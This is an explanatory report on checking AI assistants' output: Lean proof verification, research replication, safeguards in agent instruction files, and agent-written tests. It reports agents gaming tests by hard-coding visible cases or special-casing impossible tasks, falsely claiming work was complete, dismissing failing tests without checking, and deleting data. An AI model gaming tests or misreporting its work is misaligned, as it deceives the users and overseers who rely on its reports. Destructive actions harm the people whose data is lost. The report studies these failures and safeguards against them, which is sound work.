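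In *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (2026), the economist Scott Wallsten describes a much more thorough check, which he used in a real evaluation of six American programmes that subsidise broadband. Claude assembled the data, ran the statistics and drafted some of the text. Wallsten chose the questions and the comparison groups, reviewed the results at each step, and read some but not all of the code. The project took about two weeks, whereas he would once have needed a year and a research assistant.

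Wallsten then had Codex, which comes from a different vendor than Claude, write its own code to repeat every family of regressions. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two differed because of rounding errors. This is strong evidence that the statistical code did what he intended. It is better evidence than rerunning Claude's code would give, because a mistake in that code would not automatically appear in Codex's.

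The agreement between Codex and Claude is weaker evidence that the conclusions are right. Codex started from the data Claude had assembled, and it checked substantial parts of how Claude had built that data, but not necessarily all. If Claude had wrongly merged two datasets in a part Codex didn't check, both programs would have reached the same wrong answer. A poor comparison group would also have affected both programs' results. Wallsten's account covers a single project by an experienced economist, who could judge the comparison groups himself.

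Some people evidently skip even a basic read-through. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference and ten other papers that contain invented placeholder results or blanks. One has a note under its tables saying "all values are simulated placeholder results". Shah notes that the examples don't establish whether AI was involved. Either way, an author who had read the final version closely should have noticed the placeholders and blanks.

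### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematics has a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can verify each step. If the proof skips a case or relies on an unproved claim, Lean rejects it. A user doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, but must still make sure Lean checked the right theorem.

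Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean might let a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

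Lean would accept the false statement as properly written, but would reject any attempted proof of it. A more dangerous mistake is a statement that is true and provable but isn't the theorem in the paper. OpenAI's release of mathematics in October 2026 included Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, or 13 per cent, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume so.

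Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom Math, an AI company, used agents to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected the proof. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list could make the theorem easier to prove, so a human check is still worthwhile.

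Users also need to run the check themselves, or find someone who can. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated the code on his computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The computer then ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. He declined to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

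The statement of that proof does exclude zero. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared the code with the papers behind it. One AI agent listed the differences between a paper and the code, and another checked the list against both and corrected errors in it. The final theorem was the right one. Some intermediate results were narrower than those in the papers or used different definitions, but Asher found no mathematical errors in the papers or the code.

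Such differences matter when someone wants to know whether a written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. An AI translating an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but a reader still can't rely on the steps in the paper.

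Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

### The errors that Axiom found

The classification of finite simple groups is a good test of what mechanical checking can add, because experts had already studied the proof for decades. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that produced about 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

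The work exposed many errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing conditions. A specialist may fill in a missing condition without noticing, but Lean rejects any step that lacks a condition it needs. Axiom counted 34 places with more serious problems, where its proof had to depart from the published record.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they proved it in a different way.

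In this case, checking the AI's work also uncovered an error in the human literature. An ordinary citation check would have missed it, since the article existed and did state the theorem. A user who looked it up would have correctly concluded that the theorem was proved, but for a bad reason. Few researchers could repeat this check, because it took a company's staff and a great deal of computing, and most fields have no equivalent of Lean.

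### What still needs judgement

Outside mathematics, a checker often has to judge whether the work is good, even when every fact in it is right. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the work to the standards Epoch expects of its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average.

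In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two newer ones in the title. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, even though the two newer models lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

In the October test, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that needed judgement. They suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Users can't catch this problem by looking up references or rerunning code. An experienced researcher would see that the plan was too vague, but a newcomer might well approve it.

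Epoch's scores probably somewhat understate how well the models do its work overall, because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The tasks also come from one organisation, which set and graded them itself.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from Nature Portfolio, describes another test, run by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. They gave the research questions from two new papers to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

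The system ran hundreds of experiments, wrote decent literature reviews and caught some of its own fabrications, but the researchers gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. It had committed to a hypothesis too early, had not reconsidered when its methods failed, and had reviewed its own work too leniently. Some other researchers blamed the harness and thought tighter controls would fix part of the problem. The scores are a rough guide, because they cover only two papers and the researchers who gave them may have favoured their own approach.

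Asking another AI to judge the work may not solve this. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the automated reviewer it tested "cannot be trusted in isolation", and that reviewers who could also inspect the underlying files found other kinds of failure.

### How this differs from checking code

In the online shop, the supplier test catches the date error even if the developer has forgotten the supplier. Checking a Lean proof is similarly automatic once somebody has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one, and checking parts of a data analysis is nearly so. But no command will detect that a literature review has misread a trial or relied on a weak one.

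Errors in research can also last longer because nothing stops working. If the shop books deliveries for the wrong month, a customer will complain, but a fabricated reference doesn't make a paper read any worse, and other authors may copy it into their own bibliographies.

Omitted papers are the hardest problem to detect. A diff shows the lines an agent deleted, but a bibliography doesn't show the papers an assistant never found or decided to leave out. In the stroke example, the assistant could cite three real trials and describe each accurately while omitting the largest trial, which found no benefit. Every citation would pass a check, and the user would notice the omission only if they already knew about the missing trial or did their own search.

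## Which safeguards recur, and did users arrive at them independently?

Eight safeguards recur across surveys, instruction files, incident accounts and descriptions of how people work with AI assistants. Many of the written versions come from templates, shared packages, vendors' guides or AI models, and the underlying practices are mostly older than the assistants. Their recurrence is therefore weak evidence that users discovered them independently. There is better evidence that many users separately ran into the same failures, especially assistants claiming to have finished work they hadn't and taking destructive actions.

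### The eight safeguards

The table's survey figures come from Wu and colleagues, its figures for instruction files from Zarzycki, and its count of saved plans from *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026). "Practitioner writing" means blog posts and shared packages in which people describe how they work.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | Frequency, where known | Failure it answers |
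|---|---|---|---|
| An executable check the agent must pass | Surveys, files, research use, practitioner writing | 38% of respondents rely on tests in review; 49.7% of projects with instruction files require verification before completion | False completion reports; a fix that breaks something else |
| Evidence attached to a claim of completion | Files, research use, practitioner writing | 27.2% of files with rules on pull request descriptions require it | Claims about tests or reverts that never happened |
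| An approved plan before edits | Files, incidents, practitioner writing | Saved plans in 10 of 36,710 projects; private use unknown | A misunderstood task or a poor approach |
| Small changes kept within the request | Field observation, files, practitioner writing | 6.3% of files with rules on commit messages require one logical change per commit | Unrequested changes; diffs too long to read |
| A reviewer with a fresh context or a different model | Surveys, research use, practitioner writing | 12% of respondents use another AI tool to review code | Mistakes that the first agent overlooks |
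| Limited access, and approval for destructive actions | Surveys, files, incidents, research use | 53% of respondents restrict access; 63% require approval or a warning | Deleted data; use of secrets |
| Backups and easy reversal | Incidents, practitioner writing | Unknown | Damage that the other checks failed to prevent |
| A log of the agent's actions | Surveys, research use | 20% of respondents | Actions that leave no trace in the diff |

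The percentages have different bases, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a more common safeguard. For example, the 27.2 per cent for evidence is a share of only the 1,345 files with rules on pull request descriptions. It amounts to about 366 files, or under 6 per cent of the 6,578 whose contents Zarzycki analysed.

Several of these safeguards also appear in skills, the reusable procedures that an agent loads when it needs them. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) examines 180 skills, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering. A third had steps for verifying the output, and half covered recovery from failures. In addition, 63 per cent had instructions for dealing with the user, often to ask for consent before steps such as merging a pull request or deleting a branch. Because the sample gave every area equal weight, these figures don't describe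 skills in general.

Few projects seem to combine the safeguards. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) looked in code repositories for eight mechanisms for governing agents, including accepting work only when evidence supports it and expanding an agent's autonomy gradually. Projects mostly had isolated mechanisms instead of an integrated system. Developers may keep other mechanisms in private settings, but the complete routines that some practitioners publish are probably not typical.

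### What practitioners' routines require

Addy Osmani, who works on Gemini at Google, published one of the most detailed routines in January 2026. As Osmani explains in *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026* (2026), it has roughly six steps:

1. Have the model ask questions until the requirements and unusual cases are clear, then save the answers as a specification with a testing strategy.
2. Have a model turn the specification into a plan of small tasks, and correct the plan.
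3. Give the agent one task at a time, along with the code and documentation it needs.
4. Tell the agent to run the tests after each task and fix any failures.
5. Read the code, and sometimes ask a different model to review it.
6. Commit the change before starting the next task, so that there is always a recent version to return to.

Osmani merges only code that he understands. His *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) adds a "PR contract" for pull requests. Whoever submits a change states its purpose in a sentence or two and supplies proof that it works, such as test results, screenshots or logs. They also state its risk, identify the parts that AI wrote, and name one or two places where a reviewer should look. If a change touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, a person must also consider how an attacker could exploit it.

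The same post quotes Peter Steinberger, an experienced developer who leaves most of the code unread, though he watches the agent's output as it appears and looks at key parts. Osmani thinks solo developers can work this way if they have extensive tests, but that teams still need a person to approve each change.

Jesse Vincent's *Superpowers* packages a similar routine as a set of skills that anyone can install. It has seven steps:

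1. The agent asks what the user wants, explores alternatives and presents a design for approval.
2. It creates a separate copy of the project and confirms that the existing tests pass before it changes anything.
3. It writes a plan made up of tasks that should take two to five minutes each, with exact file locations and a way to verify each task.
4. It gives each task to a fresh subagent and reviews the result twice, first against the specification and then for code quality. Alternatively, it works in batches and stops for a person to check.
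5. For each piece of code, it writes a test, watches the test fail, writes just enough code to pass and commits the result. It deletes any code written before its test.
6. Between tasks, it reviews the work against the plan, and a critical problem blocks further progress.
7. At the end, it runs the tests again and lets the user merge, keep or discard the work.

Vincent describes these workflows as mandatory. But they consist mainly of text that the model reads, so they have the same weakness as other written instructions.

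In the online shop, either routine would probably catch the broken supplier import if the supplier test existed. Neither would necessarily stop the agent from rewriting old orders, because an agent working in a separate copy of the code can still connect to the same database. Both routines mainly concern code, while the detailed accounts of limiting agents' access come mostly from people who had lost data, such as Grigorev, who stopped letting agents run infrastructure commands.

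Scott Wallsten's broadband study used a similar check in research, with a second vendor's model repeating the regressions using its own code. Osmani's check is less demanding because the second model only reads code the first has written.

### A theory built from 3,100 documents

A handful of published routines can't show what developers in general believe. Agarwal and colleagues therefore collected 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles that might discuss code review. They used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, kept those from 2025 and 2026, and randomly sampled 3,100.

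Three AI coders then labelled the ideas in each passage. One had neutral instructions, one looked for ways AI might damage code review, and one for ways it might help. They produced 4,838 distinct labels, each tied to word-for-word quotations. The researchers also tried extracting causal claims automatically, but many of the 15,029 results were shallow or redundant, so they built the theory largely by hand.

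The theory links 26 factors, such as the amount of code awaiting review, through 67 causal relationships. Its central argument is that agents produce more code than people can review carefully, so reviewers look less closely. Polished code also makes them less cautious. They then miss more defects and learn less about the code, which makes their later reviews worse.

Five of the constructs are especially relevant to safeguards:

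- **Review depth** is the attention a reviewer gives a change. Greater depth catches more defects but takes longer.
- **Scepticism** towards AI code increases depth and can counteract the effect of polished code.
- **Reviewer skill** makes a review both faster and more effective. AI assistance can add to it, while less practice at coding and reviewing can erode it.
- **Review policy** determines what needs review, by whom and against which checklist. A demanding policy increases depth.
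- **Automated review** gets changes through faster, but replacing human review with it weakens a team's shared knowledge of the code.

Practitioners disagreed about the direction of three relationships, including whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality and security. Some said automated reviewers catch real defects, including security holes that span several files. Others said these tools miss subtle faults, such as errors that appear only under heavy load, and raise false alarms about safe code. Agarwal and colleagues don't settle the dispute, but they expect the answer to depend on how capable the automated reviewer is, how expert the people are, and how the team adapts its process.

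The third dispute is about whether review policies cause delay. Requiring a person to approve every change slows a team down, whereas requiring approval only for risky changes can speed it up. This dispute may be easier to resolve, because the two sides seem to have different policies in mind.

The theory helps identify which mechanisms people believe in, but it doesn't establish how common each belief is or whether the mechanisms are real. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately searched for opposing views and did not filter threads by popularity, which helped them find minority opinions. Some of the documents may be AI-written, and about a third of the web articles they collected came from a chosen set of sites that included companies selling coding agents and review tools. The theory covers only code review, so it has little bearing on backups or database access.

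The opinions in the 3,100 documents are not all independent, although Agarwal and colleagues describe their sources as independent. Someone who complains on Reddit that reviewers are "rubber-stamping" AI code may have seen the problem at work or read about it in another thread.

### How safeguards spread

Osmani describes the routine as one that many experienced developers are discovering, and writes that the most successful teams have "converged" on something like the PR contract, but doesn't identify those teams. The published routines are also connected, though the writers may well have found each practice useful for themselves. Osmani credits Vincent as an inspiration for working in separate copies of a project, and borrows the programmer Simon Willison's description of models as over-confident. Willison (2026) in turn mentions a tip about skills picked up from Vincent's post.

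A package spreads much faster than a blog post. Willison (2025) recounts in *Superpowers*, a short post about the launch, that Vincent released the package in October 2025, just after Claude Code introduced plugins. Its GitHub page has since gained 271,100 stars, but stars are bookmarks, not a count of users, and Vincent's team writes that it doesn't know how many people use the package. Eleven coding tools can install it, some from their vendor's official marketplace.

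One of the package's skills, *Verification Before Completion*, shows how copying can look like agreement. It forbids any completion claim without "fresh verification evidence". The skills.sh registry, a public catalogue of skills, also lists skills with the same name under the accounts wln and joshuadavidthomas, and both repeat the central rule word for word. A search for this safeguard would therefore find three owners, even though one author wrote the rule.

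People often copy skills and seldom change them. Gao and colleagues compared 18,463 skills from that registry with 23,199 from individual projects and found 3,709 matching pairs, of which 70.3 per cent were nearly identical. Among the reused skills for software engineering, 53 per cent had no later edits. These figures may understate the copying, because the study matched skills by name and would miss renamed copies.

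When people did edit skills, they mostly adapted tools, file locations and project knowledge. They almost never changed the parts about how the agent should deal with users, monitor its work or recover from failures. Those parts may already have worked well, or nobody may have examined them. Either way, an unchanged safety step in a copied skill is weak evidence that its new owner needed it.

Instruction files spread in similar ways. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that 28.7 per cent of the lines in a collection of Cursor rules exactly duplicated lines in other projects, and some of these lines came from a public collection of templates. Zarzycki found that only 3.4 per cent of projects with instruction files contained a paragraph shared word for word with at least two other owners. The two figures are compatible because a line is much easier to duplicate than a paragraph and the studies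 covered different files.

AI models also write some of the instructions. Claude Code and Codex each have an "/init" command that drafts an instruction file, and Zarzycki found likely signs of such a command in 15.8 per cent of projects with these files. In 17.7 per cent, the commit that created the file carried an AI tool's signature. Including shared text and blocks inserted by other software, 33.1 per cent of the projects had at least one trace of reuse or AI assistance.

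That figure doesn't measure how many verification rules were copied. A developer may have added the rule by hand to a generated file, and most files had later edits. But many tools leave no signature, so the remaining two-thirds may not be original. Developers on different projects who ask the same model for an instruction file may also get similar advice without copying one another.

Vendors are another shared source of safeguards. Anthropic published a guide in July 2026 on turning manual checks into skills, and its general advice for Claude Code includes using tests, plans and fresh reviewers. Users who follow this guidance will end up with similar workflows. Vendors also learn from users, so a safeguard that both recommend could have started with either.

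The oldest shared source of these safeguards is software engineering. Developers reviewed code, wrote tests and kept backups long before language models existed, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1976 paper on formal code inspection. Osmani presents the routine as established engineering discipline applied to AI. A developer who asks an agent to run the tests may be asking for what they would expect from a colleague. That is a good reason to want the check, but it doesn't show that the developer had noticed a particular weakness in the agent.

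### How much a thousand copies are worth

Suppose 1,000 online shops install the same template, which tells the agent to run the full test suite before reporting success. A researcher would find the rule in 1,000 projects, but perhaps only the template's author had ever seen an agent skip the tests. In that case, only one person would have arrived at the rule from experience.

Survey statisticians have a simple formula for similar problems. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

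n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. When ρ is 0, all 1,000 count. When ρ is 1, as with pure copies, they count as one. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 1,000 observations to the equivalent of about ten. Nobody has measured ρ for agents' instructions, so this only illustrates how quickly modest copying can shrink the evidence.

Abubakar and colleagues screened 36,710 projects and found 85 saved plan files, 40 of which had a section on testing or validation. But one developer had contributed 67 of the 85, so the collection mostly reflects one person's habits. Counting files would therefore greatly exaggerate how widely developers agree on what belongs in a plan.

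A count of files can also include the same instructions twice. Zarzycki found 2,388 projects with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md file, and in most of them one file only pointed to the other.

Copied safeguards are still some evidence of demand. Someone who installs one presumably expects it to help, and someone who keeps it after months of use has probably not found it intolerable. Copies are weaker evidence about whether the unconfigured tool fails, especially when the safeguard came in a package with a dozen others.

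Users independently running into the same failure is stronger evidence of a gap in a tool's defaults than users independently inventing the same check. Grigorev did not invent backups, but he changed his own after losing a database. His loss is separate evidence of the danger, regardless of what he had read about backups.

The evidence is better by that standard, because the false completion reports in the survey by Wu and colleagues and the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected from GitHub come from many different users. Publicity can affect what people notice and report, but a complaint about one's own project is harder to copy than a rule.

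### What better evidence would look like

Dates would help to distinguish rules that users devised themselves from rules they copied. If a rule appeared in several unconnected projects before any popular guide or package recommended it, those projects are unlikely to have copied it from one. Such cases are probably a minority, because in Zarzycki's data about 78 per cent of the projects that now have instruction files created their first one in 2026, after the release of *Superpowers*. The age of a file is also an imprecise measure, since its owner may have added the verification rule much later.

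Different wording can be evidence that users arrived at a safeguard independently, but it is easy to misread. An account called archieindian lists another *Verification Before Completion*, which replaces the original's strict rule with a checklist of passing tests, files in the expected places and working responses from online services. It is probably an adaptation of Vincent's skill, because it has the same title and belongs to a collection called "openclaw-superpowers", though the text alone could pass for a separate idea.

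Finding the same safeguard in several tools would be stronger evidence that users arrived at it independently if the tools were separate. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, reads instruction files in AGENTS.md and Cursor formats, and that OpenCode reads both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. A single file can therefore put the same rule into several tools. The users also overlap. In Zarzycki's census, projects about language models or agents made up 27.9 per cent of those with instruction files, but 13.3 per cent of similar projects without them. People who build such projects are more likely than most to read the same posts about agents.

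Parallels outside coding are more convincing evidence that users arrived at safeguards independently, because a researcher is less likely to have installed a developer's template. Kevin Buzzard isolated Anthropic's Lean code before running it, and researchers open cited papers to see whether they exist. These checks resemble coders' safeguards of restricting access and requiring evidence that work is complete, though they address different failures. Here too, people draw on older habits, since economists repeated one another's analyses and scholars looked up references long before they had AI assistants.

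A record of what prompted each safeguard would be the most useful evidence, but few of the projects in Zarzycki's census provide one. If people mostly wrote rules for controlling agents after seeing agents fail, one would expect more of these rules in projects with more AI-signed commits. Zarzycki tested this and found that those projects had slightly fewer rules about the agent's conduct and slightly fewer prohibitions, relative to the length of their instructions, and about as many rules on permissions.

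This is weak evidence against the idea that the rules grew out of experience. Many tools leave no signature in a commit, and experienced users may enforce their checks with hooks, which the census didn't cover. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, most respondents said they changed rules to correct AI errors, which supports the idea.

Zarzycki has released the labels for each statement, so researchers could compare how often the rule to verify work appears in files with and without signs of copying. They could then trace when the rule first appeared in each project and ask a sample of the people who added it what had happened just before.

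So far, the evidence that users independently saw the need for a safeguard is strongest for limited access and backups. Grigorev and Replit used different tools, suffered separate losses and responded by limiting what an agent could damage. The need for executable checks is also well supported, because surveys, incident reports and experiments all document assistants falsely reporting that work was complete. It is harder to tell whether users arrived at approved plans independently. Cursor introduced its planning mode in early October 2025, the same month that Vincent released *Superpowers*, and many people may have started planning because their tools encouraged it.

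### Safeguards that rarely recur

Few respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues logged agents' actions, and the routines of Osmani and Vincent record little beyond the history of code changes. Logging may be rare because few people need it, but there are other possible explanations.

Some users may not add a log because the harness already keeps one. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenClaw saves a transcript of every session. But a transcript only works as a check if somebody reads it, and most people have little reason to until something goes wrong. In the online shop, the agent's changes to old orders could appear in the log but would not appear in the diff, and a developer who had never lost data might not think to check the log.

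Written security rules are also scarce. Zarzycki applied the categories of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues to a newer and more popular set of projects, and estimated that 28 per cent of instruction files covered security, compared with 17 per cent of the same types of file in the older study. The two sets of projects differ too much to show a trend, but the gap shows that how scarce these rules are depends on which projects are studied.

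Developers who do write security rules may not know whether anything enforces them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a setting that blocks commands can't enforce a rule against putting customers' addresses in error messages, because that rule concerns the code the agent writes. The method found about two-thirds of the eligible rules, so the estimate may not hold for the rest.

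Yan points out that developers get no feedback on which rules a control will enforce. One developer may therefore believe that a written rule has solved the problem and add nothing else, while another may decide that written rules are useless and rely on a sandbox. A count of instruction files would record a safeguard for the first developer and none for the second, who may be better protected.

Saved plans are rare for a different reason. Coding tools can show a plan and ask for approval without saving a copy in the project, so the ten projects where Abubakar and colleagues found saved plans are almost no guide to how often people plan. The researchers searched only three folders that particular tools use, and they think private use is probably much more common.

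Finally, users may need a safeguard they can't build. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a design study with 17 practitioners and a follow-up survey of 43 software professionals, carried out with Lund University. A model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so a reviewer can't tell which parts were routine and which were guesses. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, proposes marking risk and confidence on individual parts of a change. Osmani's PR contract has authors do something similar by hand, by requiring them to say where reviewers should look. But an author who hasn't understood the agent's code may not know which parts are doubtful, and a line in a context file can't identify them.

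## Do agents' own tests and AI reviewers catch the errors that matter?

An agent's own tests can catch slips in its code, but they often miss its misreadings of the task because the agent bases the tests on the same misreading. AI reviewers miss many of these errors too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models whether finished code was correct. The models were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both checks work better when they include something the agent didn't have, such as a test somebody else wrote.

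### How a test can confirm a misreading

Suppose the online shop's agent applies "read dates day first" to every date, including those in the American supplier's files. It changes the function, then writes a test that loads a supplier file containing 03/04/2026 and expects 3 April. The test passes and will keep passing, although the supplier meant 4 March.

A test compares what the code does with an expected result. If the expected result comes from the agent's understanding of the task, the test can catch code that doesn't do what the agent intended, but it can't catch the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

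*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much existing code influences the tests that models write. The researchers collected wrong solutions that five models had written to short Python tasks, leaving out any that failed more than half of the reference tests. Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone exposed 25 per cent of the faults. Tests they wrote after the faulty code exposed only about 14 per cent, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference. Both rates are low partly because the models were small and the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

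Larger models have a similar tendency. For *SpecGuardBench* (2026), Zhong, Chen and colleagues had four agents write checks for 291 requirements from real Python projects. Each agent saw the requirement and a correct program but wasn't told that the program was correct. The checks missed a planted violation on 18 to 35 per cent of tasks and rejected an acceptable program on 15 to 27 per cent. The projects' own tests had also missed these violations, so agents would probably do better on ordinary bugs.

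On 100 of the tasks, the researchers then showed the agents the faulty program instead. Claude Opus 5 caught the violation on 33 tasks, down from 66. GPT-5.6-sol caught it on 78, down from 83, but its checks rejected the correct program on 29 tasks, up from four. The program the agents saw influenced their checks even though their instructions were to follow the requirement.

Agents can write strong tests for code that already works. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that Claude's tests caught about 75 per cent of the faults planted in programs, compared with 65 for Cursor, 55 for Codex and 57 for human developers. But this method treats the original program as correct, so the scores show how well the tests would detect a later mistake, not whether the code did the right thing to begin with.

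### How well passing tests predict correct code

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own tests with hidden tests. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, each extending the last. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests 52.7 per cent of the time when a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, and 45.2 per cent of the time when it ended with a failing test. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, the figures were 68.6 and 68.1 per cent, so its last test result gave almost no indication of whether the code worked.

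Testing did help the agents find and fix errors, but the comparison doesn't capture those fixes because it covers only the finished stages. Even so, an agent that keeps editing until its tests pass will usually end with passing tests, whether or not it understood the task.

The researchers also examined 239 stages that failed even though the earlier work was sound and the agent's own tests covered every acceptance criterion and passed. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54 per cent of them, and a missed case or unfinished part in 24 per cent. In a sample of 60, the first hidden-test requirement that the code failed always had a basis in the specifications or the existing code, so the agents could have known about it.

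Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent blamed an unrelated or older problem. It had checked this in only 23 of those cases, by running the same test on the code it had started from.

Tests can be correct but incomplete. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 644 changes by four models passed the functional tests, but 221 (34 per cent) violated a constraint stated in the task. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a build tool that passed all its agent-written tests but could initially build little more than a simple C program. More demanding builds exposed gaps that took about another week to fix.

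An agent that scores much higher on visible cases than on hidden ones may have fitted its work to the examples it could see. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents, 11 runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of these runs had hard-coded its two visible cases. However, *OWE-Bench* (2026) cautions that such a gap can also come from harder hidden cases or random variation. It examines seven tasks where practice scores were an especially poor guide, and in five of them the main problem was that the agent had not tested its work on cases like the hidden ones.

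### How often agents game a test

An agent can also make a failing test pass without fixing the code. In the shop, it could change the supplier test to expect 3 April, or add a line that returns 4 March only for the file used in the test.

Researchers measure how often agents cheat on tests by giving them tasks whose tests contradict the description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) introduced this method and found that leading models often cheated, and that stronger models generally cheated more.

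The current models tested in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) don't follow that order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 per cent), while the stronger Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 per cent and the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 per cent. The models added special cases to their code and left no edited tests behind, so a reviewer looking only for weakened tests would miss what they did.

Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's system prompt telling it not to special-case tests. On the same 60 tasks, its cheating fell from 22 cases to one. Some written rules can work, even though agents in other experiments often ignored instructions in context files.

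Cheating appears to be rarer when the task is possible. In Dhuri's experiment with small web services, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which is expected when the task asks for new tests. Dhuri found no step where an agent marked a test to be skipped, or where the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 of their steps. Codex's false completion reports in that experiment came from how it interpreted the rules, not from tampering.

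### Does it help to tell agents to write tests first?

The *Superpowers* skills tell the agent to write a failing test before the code (test-driven development). *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) evaluated this practice with a small open model on 100 real issues from Python projects. It compared the usual prompt with instructions to write tests first, and with a version that also showed the agent which existing tests its changes could affect.

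| Result | Usual prompt | Tests first | Tests first, with affected tests listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Changes produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Changes that broke at least one existing test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

A few very damaging changes produced most of the difference in the last row, where test-first instructions appear to do harm and the list of tests appears to help a lot. With test-first instructions, four changes caused 683 of the 799 failures, and under the usual prompt two caused 402 of the 562. The number of changes that broke something hardly varied. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the instructions made this model more destructive, though it is good evidence that they didn't help it solve more issues.

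Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, used stronger models and more tasks. They told two models that nearly always wrote tests to stop, and asked two that wrote them less often to create at least one new test file. All four could still run the projects' existing tests.

| Model | Instruction | Issues solved, out of 500 | Change in input tokens | Change in output tokens |
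|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359, then 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371, then 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317, then 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300, then 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the differences in solved issues was statistically significant. For Kimi, though, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 1, so its new tests may have helped a little, but they also roughly doubled the text it had to process. In the test files of the five models that wrote enough to analyse, commands that printed a value outnumbered those that checked one, so the agents were often using the files to explore how the code behaved rather than to test it.

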